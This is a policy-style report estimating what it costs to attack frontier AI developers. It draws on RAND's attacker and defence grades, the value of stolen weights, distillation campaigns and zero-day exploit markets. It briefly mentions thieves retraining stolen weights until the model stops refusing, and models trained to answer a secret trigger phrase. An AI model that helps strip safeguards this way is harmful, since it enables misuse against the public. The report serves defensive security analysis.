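# Estimating and raising the cost of attacking frontier AI developers

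## What it costs to attack an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to steal from it, and it spends money to stop them. How well that spending works depends on the cost of attack, which is the money, staff, time and tools an attacker must use, and the risks they must take, to succeed. Nobody publishes this cost, so security leads, insurers and officials have to estimate it. They can then compare it with what the attacker stands to gain and judge whether a proposed defence would change the comparison.

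### What an attacker could take

An attacker's most obvious target is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research institute RAND, singles out the weights because they contain the result of all the spending on training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only two more things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

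Most people who use a model do not need to read the weights file itself, so a developer can keep a small number of copies on guarded servers and let staff work through software that does not permit copying. The file is also very large, so the developer can watch for large transfers.

Research ideas are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit in a few sentences. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Source code falls between weights and ideas. It consists of files, like weights, but researchers keep it on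 many machines and discuss it all day.

Weights and ideas also differ in what the thief gains. Stolen weights immediately give the thief one working model. A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it and nobody else discovers it first. Depending on the idea, its value may last for weeks or years.

The worked examples here use a hypothetical developer with invented figures. It spent $2 billion over 12 months on a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes. The model is four months ahead of the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), and 50 people have access to its weights. If the developer capped data leaving the servers that hold the weights at 100 kilobytes a second, copying all the weights out would take about 230 days, nearly twice as long as the lead lasts. RAND's experts disagreed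 sharply about such caps. Some thought them very useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A cap also would not stop a researcher from describing a training technique in conversation.

### Measuring a defence by what it costs to defeat

Judging a defence by the attacker's costs is an idea from security economics. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, which he presented in December 2001, Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology does. He later recalled in *Security Economics* that people often date the field from that paper. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers who disputed a withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks, which had to prove the customer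 wrong, spent less on security and suffered much less fraud.

If a state stole a model that could help someone build weapons, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company that developed it. The company's own expected losses would therefore justify less protection than the public might want.

Anderson also explained why the defender's budget is a poor measure of safety. In his example, a large program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A part-time attacker has 1,000 hours a year and the defender has 10 million. In a year the attacker finds about one flaw and the defender about 10,000, yet the chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10 per cent, which do not follow from his inputs; the corrected figures strengthen his argument.) He noted that the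 defender can do better if one repair removes a whole class of flaws, or if the security-critical part of the program is made small enough to check completely.

In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, Schechter and Smith (2003) asked how high a system's "cost to break" must be to make theft unprofitable. They defined this as the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw in the system. They pointed out that a company cannot answer the question by looking only at its own valuables, because a flaw in a widely used product gives the thief a way into every organisation that uses it.

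Their simplest case is a thief who robs one victim after another with the same exploit, that is, the same working method of using a flaw. Let *s* be the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* the loot, *c* the chance that the thief ends up convicted, *F* the punishment expressed in money, and *d* the chance that a theft exposes the exploit, after which the software's maker repairs the flaw. One theft is worth *sL − cF* on average. With probability 1 − *d* the exploit survives for another theft of the same value, and so on. Adding up the series gives the value of the exploit to the thief:

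V = (sL − cF) / d

Suppose, for illustration, that the loot is worth $10 million, half of all attempts succeed, and the thief runs no risk of conviction. Each attempt is then worth $5 million on average. The exploit is worth $20 million if one attempt in four exposes it, and $10 million if one in two does. A defender who can't block or punish the thief can therefore still halve the exploit's value by doubling the chance that each attempt exposes it.

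Schechter and Smith's analysis applies only in part to state espionage, because it assumes an outsider who wants money and will not attack at an expected loss. They treated insiders and competitors separately, and those cases are closer to the theft of a frontier model. An insider typically commits one crime against one target, so the defender can compare the loot directly with the cost to break. A competitor cares about one victim or a few, and will look for weaknesses in how that victim has configured its systems or organised its security. A state can spread the cost of a flaw in common software over many operations, and also pay separately to exploit weaknesses specific to the AI developer.

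### Five kinds of cost

Schechter and Smith could measure every cost in dollars because the thief they modeled wanted money. When the attacker is a state, it is safer to list five kinds of cost before converting any of them to dollars.

Money is the easiest cost to count. Attackers spend it on exploits, equipment and bribes, and even states have limited budgets. RAND cited an allegation that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations. Skilled people are a separate constraint, since a government can't always hire the people it can afford. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but that total doesn't show how many could work against a well-defended target. Time matters more in AI than in most espionage because the model becomes outdated while the operation runs. Attackers may also need scarce tools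 such as zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Finally, attackers risk exposure. If the victim notices, it may repair the flaw or cut off the attacker's access, and the attack may lead to an arrest or a diplomatic quarrel.

A state can trade some of these for others. It can save time by assigning more people or using a tool it would rather have kept, or it can wait for someone to leave a server unpatched. Exposure is harder to value in money, because its consequences depend on how the victim and its government choose to respond.

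RAND also warned that such estimates often mistakenly count the full cost of tools the attacker already has. A flaw giving remote control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but the strongest states keep a stock of such tools and reuse them. Their marginal cost, the extra cost of one more operation, is far below the cost of building the capability from nothing. An estimate needs both figures, but the marginal cost matters more for a state that already has the tools. It is not zero, because each use risks exposing the tool.

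### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

The scale in RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public attempt to quantify attackers' resources. It has five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five grades of defence, called security levels (SL1 to SL5). RAND set each security level to stop the attacker grade of the same number. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation, and the right-hand column lists only a few of RAND's measures.

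| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Typical case | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: commercial security tools, multifactor login |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professionals after easy targets | SL2: weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3: restricted access to weights, copy-resistant software, two independent layers of security |
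| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, four layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the strongest states | SL5: storage on a fully isolated network, eight layers |

The budget column does not cover all of an attacker's resources. OC4 and OC5 operations also draw on a state's existing infrastructure, legal cover and power to intercept communications, and an OC3 insider may have almost no money but have legitimate access. RAND thinks that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budgets also rise unevenly, with a hundredfold increase from OC4 to OC5, so an attack estimated to cost $80 million is not close to any grade.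 RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum.

A system at security level 4 (SL4) would probably withstand an operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million, but that does not mean it would cost $10 million to break. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since presented a design for purpose-built SL5 sites, with the drawbacks of limited connectivity and fixed software.

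A security level also holds only if the developer meets it everywhere. RAND stresses that extra spending against software break-ins does not make up for a gap in physical or personnel security, so any estimate has to consider each route an attacker could take and the defenses along it. For the invented developer, the 50 people with access to the weights are one such gap. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

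Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to research ideas. They listed 44 attack vectors, or ways to get at the ideas, compared with 38 for weights in 2024. Six were new, and most of these involved learning from people rather than machines, such as drawing an employee into conversation, approaching former employees or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and the risks from former staff. The cost of an attack therefore depends on which of the company's assets the attacker wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that secures its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. A state would need to spend much less to get that developer's ideas than its weights.

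All these grades are expert judgement. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff, industry specialists and employees of AI companies. They scored how feasible each attack would be against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. The 2026 report relied on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten who contributed separately. RAND found real cases of most of the attack methods for weights, but no comparable record supports the headcounts and budgets. Many state operations never become public, so a count of known attacks would understate the threat. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, the grades that matter most for an estimate about states.

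Some have held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, which would make imperfect security against states a waste of money. Others reply that states also have limited specialists and tools, so raising the cost of attacks makes states attack less often, even if it never stops the attacks they care about most.

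## Estimating the most a state would pay for stolen AI technology

Raising the cost of a particular theft will deter a state only if the cost approaches what the theft is worth to it. This worth is the ceiling price, the most a rational attacker would spend on a theft certain to succeed. It depends on the value of the stolen technology, the cost of using it, and what the state could do instead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state expects to gain $900 million from a certain model and would spend $100 million on computers and staff to use it. Having the model is then worth $800 million. The state could also download a weaker model free of charge, spend $150 million improving and running it, and gain $700 million, which would leave it $550 million better off without stealing anything. It should therefore pay at most $250 million for the theft. If *A* is the value of the stolen model,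 *U* the cost of using it, *B* the value of the best substitute and *C* the full cost of that substitute, then:

ceiling price = (A − U) − (B − C)

If no substitute is worth its cost, the second bracket is zero. If the substitute is as good as the stolen model, *A* and *B* cancel, and the ceiling is the money the theft saves, *C − U*. An operation with an even chance of success is worth at most half the ceiling to the state, or $125 million here, and less if the state expects punishment.

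### Why a state would want the technology

A state would probably not steal a model to make money from it. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a thief who sold public access to the model would have to compete on price with a developer that has far more chips. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much while free models are only a couple of months behind. A state is more likely to want to catch up, study the model, use an ability the developer withholds, or take away a rival's lead.

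A state that wants to catch up would pay for the time a stolen model saves, which is the months its own developers would have needed to reach the same level. Banerjee thinks the theft is worth much more if the developer has not yet released the model and is using it for research. He imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, which would help a lagging country leap ahead. The country would still need chips to benefit fully, because AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments.

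Banerjee thinks that, apart from the architecture, stolen weights reveal little about how the developer built the model. But if the developer trained the model on its internal documents, the thief could extract research secrets by questioning it. A reader of his post doubted that current models have been trained on such documents. A state that mainly wants to learn how to build such models would therefore do better to steal source code and research notes.

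Some developers keep their strongest models to themselves or train them to refuse requests for help with hacking or weapons. A thief with the weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Without the stolen model, the state might use its own specialists. If the model could do the work of 200 security specialists who cost $200,000 a year each (invented figures), a year's use would be worth about $40 million before running costs. The state's maximum price would be much higher if the model could do something that no specialist it can hire could do.

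A state could also publish the weights to destroy a rival's lead. It would need no chips, and the value would depend on how much the state cared about the rival's loss. Banerjee thinks this is unlikely, because it would badly damage the state's diplomatic relations and the developer could easily recognise its own model, for example by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to. A state can also lawfully hurt a rival's business by supporting free models at home. In July 2026 Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that companies were turning to open-weight models because flagship models were too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

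### Open-weight models

The cheapest substitute for a stolen model is an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state that steals a closed model therefore gets it, on average, about four months before it could download something similar.

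The lag for some abilities is far from the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities as of October 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios noted, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. That result is consistent with Amodei's estimate, since a model can match its rivals on general tests and still be worse at hacking.

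Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. Researchers who run private tests reported in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. They also warned that private tests can exaggerate the gap if the tester relies on an outside provider that runs a degraded version of the open model. The gap may matter less for practical work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

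Epoch's estimate shows how long ago the closed models were as good as the open ones are now, but a thief needs to know how long the open models will take to become as good as the stolen one. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that this is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. If open-weight developers slow down, a theft saves more than four months.

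### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is controversial.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic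 told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab had also distilled Claude, generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies claimed that these firms had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. CNN quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the critical core" of the firms' model development.

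China denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said China's progress came from self-reliance. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. The US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions.

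The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lin notes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Nobody outside the companies can fully check these claims, and Anthropic and the American government both have reason to favor the larger estimate.

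An estimate of the most China would pay depends partly on whether Beijing organised the distillation campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it was directing them. If the companies acted on their own, the state benefits from distillation without paying for it.

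Distillation would be cheap even for a state that did pay. Epoch AI reported that a developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with around 4 billion tokens, and estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. Fake accounts and staff would add to this, but the total would still be far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

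### What distillation cannot copy

Distillation does not copy the whole model. Epoch roughly estimates that it can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small distilled models lose much of the stronger model's ability. R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers trained them for and worse on other tasks.

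Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, so a company that distils another's model still has to build a system for that training. A company cannot distil a model it cannot query, and developers can keep their strongest models private or hide the reasoning behind the answers of the models they sell. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which a thief with the weights could read directly. Theft is therefore worth much more to a state that wants a withheld ability or a complete model than to one that wants a good coding assistant.

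Developers' efforts to stop distillation change this comparison. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Such safeguards protect the developer's investment, but they also make distillation a more expensive substitute for the weights, which raises the price a state would pay for them. A developer that blocks distillation should expect its weights to become a more attractive target.

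### Hiring and independent work

A state can also hire people who know how to build frontier models. This is lawful as long as they bring only their skills and not their former employer's files. Fifty experienced researchers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, far less than a training run. Persuading them to move is difficult. Epoch found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs. It also noted that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

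Developing a technology independently is slower than stealing it, but developers who follow others often move quickly because they know what is possible. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months, sometimes using much less computing power. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

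Access to chips is the main obstacle to independent work. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch's example. A state can combine approaches by downloading an open model, distilling the skills it lacks and hiring a few specialists. The ceiling price should be based on the cheapest combination that does what the state needs.

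### How a stolen model ages, and the chips it needs

Stolen weights stop helping a state catch up once free models are equally good. If the developer is four months ahead of free models and the thief needs a month to get the stolen model working, three months of the lead remain. An OC4 operation may take a year, and by then a better model than the one the state set out to steal could be free to download. The state would do better to seek lasting access and take whichever model is newest when it succeeds. The value of the theft would then depend on the developer's lead at that time.

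Other benefits last longer. A stolen model's hacking ability stays scarce until open models match it. A state that uses the model to break into foreign networks keeps the information it takes even after the model is out of date.

A thief also needs chips to run the model, and the number depends on how heavily it uses the model. At RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating a trillion tokens would cost less than $5 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. Serving a whole economy with a quadrillion tokens could cost up to $5 billion and would require chips that the state might not be able to buy.

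On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The rule makes a stolen model harder to run, but it also makes it harder to develop one independently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin cites, expects limits on overseas computing to have a major impact on pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities and uses the most computing power. He expects measures against distillation to affect the later refinement of the model sooner. A state that steals finished weights skips both stages. Chip restrictions therefore probably raise the most a state would pay for them if it still has enough chips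 to run the model, and lower it if it doesn't.

### Pricing a four-month lead

The hypothetical developer spent $2 billion over 12 months, or about $167 million a month. Without stealing anything, a state can download a model about as good as the one the developer had four months ago. The theft therefore gives the state four months of progress, which cost the developer about $667 million, a third of its total spending.

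The result depends heavily on how many months the state gains, so the table applies the same monthly rate to several assumptions. The figures are upper limits because they exclude any extra cost of running the stolen model instead of the open one.

| Assumption | Months gained | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The state gets the full four-month lead | 4 | $667 million |
| The state needs one month to get the model working | 3 | $500 million |
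| Distillation would have closed two of the four months | 2 | $333 million |
| The state gets the weights three months late | 1 | $167 million |
| The lag is 6.5 months, as Epoch found for cyber abilities | 6.5 | $1.08 billion |
| Public benchmarks show only half of a true eight-month lag | 8 | $1.33 billion |

The monthly rate is the crudest part of the calculation. It measures what the developer paid for its progress, but not what that progress is worth to anyone else. The developer also probably spent unevenly, since the final training run may have fallen in the last few months. A follower would usually pay less for the same progress, because it doesn't have to repeat all the failed experiments. The state's own companies may also have unreleased models that are better than any the public can download, so the state would gain less than four months from the theft.

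Other considerations raise the estimate. A state without enough chips could not buy four months of progress at any price, so saving that time may be worth more to it than $667 million. The same applies if it needs the model for a war or if the model speeds up its AI research. A state with lasting access could also steal later models.

Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 16 times the $10 million budget of RAND's OC4 grade. If this developer's defences could stop operations only up to OC4, a state that wanted to catch up could have good reason to pay for a larger one.

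### Why training cost is the wrong measure

The $2 billion training cost overstates the stolen model's value to a state, though companies often know that figure and can easily explain it to a board. A state that didn't steal the model would not need to repeat everything the developer did, because free models and published research have already given it most of the result.

The cost of training an old model can far exceed what a state would pay for it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, which scored about 126 on Epoch's index at its launch in March 2023. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152 and which anyone can download. A state that wanted to catch up would therefore pay nothing for GPT-4's weights now.

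Training cost can also be too low an estimate of the most a state would pay. The American agencies called DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek got through distillation. Suppose a developer spent $5 million on extra training that gave an existing model a rare ability to find software flaws, and then kept the model private. A state that could not get this ability elsewhere might rationally pay many times $5 million for the weights.

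## Pricing zero-day exploits

A state willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a model still has to get into the developer's systems, and one way in is a zero-day exploit. Unlike most other costs of an attack, exploits have price lists, published by some buyers, so estimates often start there. The lists need careful reading because they show offers for exploits, mostly on phones, rather than sale prices, and many attackers never need a zero-day.

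### Why exploits are scarce and who buys them

Software flaws are common, but few are useful to an attacker. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs in every 1,000 lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. Many of these bugs don't affect security. Some that do are in parts of the program an attacker can't reach, and others are useless until the attacker finds a second flaw to bypass the operating system's protections.

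For their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private research group they call BUSBY. The group acquired 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, developing all but nine itself. That is about 15 a year, excluding 20 to 30 recent exploits that the group withheld from the data.

Ablon and Bogart estimate that the labour in a typical exploit costs about $30,000. The estimate assumes a salary of $150,000 plus 40 per cent for the employer's other costs, a month to find the flaw, and 22 days (the median in their data) to turn it into a working exploit. It excludes equipment and searches that find nothing. Most exploits sold to governments at the time went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to short supply and the exploit's value to the buyer.

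Software makers pay researchers for flaws in order to fix them. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Brokers pay more than software makers because the flaw has to stay secret. Spyware companies need exploits for the surveillance products they sell to governments, and some criminal groups can now afford to use them too.

### What a price refers to

A flaw, a working exploit, a chain of exploits and continuing access to a target all have different prices. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that most confusion about this market comes from mixing them up.

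A flaw alone is cheap. In the mid-2010s, average rewards on two large platforms where companies pay people to report flaws were about $300 and $650. Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes skill and sometimes a lot of time. BUSBY's developers finished 71 per cent of their exploits within a month, but one took 955 days.

Breaking into a well-protected device may take a chain of several exploits, because the first gives only limited control. Buyers pay most for a complete chain. According to Security Affairs, the broker Crowdfense prices partial chains proportionally.

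Governments want access for the information it provides, and keeping that access costs money after the purchase because any software update can break an exploit chain, which then has to be repaired. Ellis illustrates this with a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year, to maintain.

Some governments pay contractors for access and let them choose the method. Leaked documents and an American indictment showed that the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each compromised email account. It charged about $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry, less than Crowdfense offers for a single exploit against a common firewall.

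### What brokers have offered

Zerodium, an exploit broker, published the first full price list in November 2015. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* shows offers of up to $50,000 for an attack through Internet Explorer or Safari, $80,000 through Chrome and $100,000 against an Android phone. The company had also advertised $1 million for a way into iPhones that year. Fortune (2016) reported that Zerodium had halved that offer by August 2016.

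Zerodium raised its iPhone offer again, to $1.5 million in September 2016 and $2 million in January 2019, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). AI research tools assembled that compilation from court records, leaks and press reports, so anyone relying on one of its figures should check the original document. In September 2019 Zerodium offered $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain, the first time it had offered more for Android than for iPhone. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's improving security might explain the change.

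Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for phone exploit chains in 2019. Its 2024 price list raised this to $5 million to $7 million for iPhones and up to $5 million for Android. 9to5Mac, drawing on TechCrunch, attributed the increase to Apple and Google improving their security and patching flaws faster.

The largest advertised figure comes from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In September 2023 it raised its offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. The company said the end user was a country outside NATO. Russian brokers may have to offer more because sanctions and the war in Ukraine discourage researchers from dealing with them. Operation Zero's chief executive instead said that Western brokers were probably paying more than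 they advertised. The compilation reports that he had cut the offer to $2.5 million by August 2025.

According to the compilation, Dellago, Simpson and Woods found in a 2022 study of broker price lists that top offers had risen by about 44 per cent a year. A rough check gives similar growth of about 35 per cent a year, from Zerodium's usual $500,000 for an iPhone chain in 2015 to the top of Crowdfense's range in 2024, though this compares two different firms.

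Prices for exploits of network equipment have hardly moved. Arghire reported in 2019 that Crowdfense would pay up to $100,000 for an exploit that let the attacker run code on a router. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which compiled prices in early 2026, shows the same $100,000 for exploits of Cisco, Fortinet and Citrix edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet.

A buyer has no reason to pay an exploit's full value if plenty of sellers can supply one. This may explain the low prices of exploits for edge devices, which TrendAI calls significantly underpriced because one exploit can open hundreds of networks. Google's researchers found that common flaws in these products included basic failures, such as not checking user input. If such flaws are easy to find, buyers should expect low prices.

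### Which sales are confirmed

Very few of these offers have led to a sale that outsiders can verify. The compilation lists about 150 prices, but most are offers, estimates or the cost of complete spyware systems. The table shows some of its better-documented sales of single exploits.

| Date | Buyer | Purchase | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2007 | A US government agency | Linux exploit from the researcher Charlie Miller | $50,000 |
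| 2013–2015 | Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company | Three exploits for Adobe Flash | $39,000 to $45,000 each |
| 2014 | Hacking Team | Windows exploit that gives the attacker wider control | $95,000 |
| 2016 | FBI | Method of unlocking an iPhone 5C | $900,000 |

Miller's sale shows that the price of an exploit depends only loosely on the exploit itself. One agency first offered him $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another offered $10,000 for the same one. The FBI paid a high price partly because it badly wanted to open a phone that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino.

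Evidence suggests that advertised prices overstate what researchers receive. Brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum, according to the compilation, which cites Dellago and colleagues. Operation Zero paid an average of about $162,000 for eight exploits that a former manager had stolen from an American defence contractor. That is under 1 per cent of its $20 million headline price, but that price was for a complete phone exploit chain, and the stolen exploits may have been for other products.

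A government may pay more than a broker's list price. A research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices. They also heard that sellers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them. Both could be true, since a broker can pay a researcher less than its list price and charge its government customer more. Middlemen who work on commission take a smaller cut, and Ellis reports rates of 15 to 17 per cent from two of them.

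### How long an exploit stays secret

A state that buys an exploit also needs it to remain useful until the operation ends. Ablon and Bogart studied 127 of BUSBY's exploits, leaving out those whose status was unclear. They measured the time from when BUSBY found each flaw until someone outside BUSBY made it public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers fitted a curve to estimate how long these would stay secret.

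The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The median was about five years. A quarter became public within 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the product it was in reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

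Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. For a stock with dead exploits removed every year, the median rate was 5.7 per cent a year. With no removals, about 40 per cent became public over the 14 years.

If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk stays constant, about 13 per cent should become public each year. The 5.7 per cent figure is lower partly because it counts exploits whose status BUSBY didn't know, and partly because it is a median of yearly rates that varied widely. The average life is the safer basis for pricing because it excludes the unclear cases.

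Even that may be too long for an attack today. Logan Brown, head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience exploits lasted closer to one year on average and three at most. The seven exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders and that later became public lasted only about 1.4 years. Ellis thinks the RAND figures "almost certainly overstate" how long exploits last now, and AI systems that find flaws may shorten that time further.

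A review in Lawfare pointed out that the data are few and may not be typical, and that public disclosure is a poor guide to how often rival intelligence agencies secretly find the same flaw. The second objection matters less here because an AI developer is safe from an exploit once the software's maker learns of the flaw and the developer installs the patch, and public disclosure happens close to that time.

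The low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are so plentiful that two groups rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people succeed. Ablon and Bogart's data can't show which is right. If flaws are plentiful, an attacker who loses an exploit can soon find another, and fixing a single flaw adds little to the cost of attack. If they are hard to find, each fix removes an exploit that the attacker can't easily replace.

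### Where attackers use zero-days

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count includes only flaws that someone has detected and disclosed, so the true number is higher.

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in products made for organisations, the highest number and share (48 per cent) Google has recorded. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of those 43. Fourteen of the 90 affected edge devices, which Google thinks is an undercount because most such devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal a break-in. Mobile operating systems accounted for 15 of the 90, and browsers for less than a tenth.

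In 2025, for the first time since it began tracking zero-days, Google attributed more of them to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. States are probably still behind much of the spyware activity, since governments are the main customers. Google attributed at least 10 zero-days to groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024, and nine to groups with a confirmed or probable financial motive. It attributed none to North Korea, down from five in 2024.

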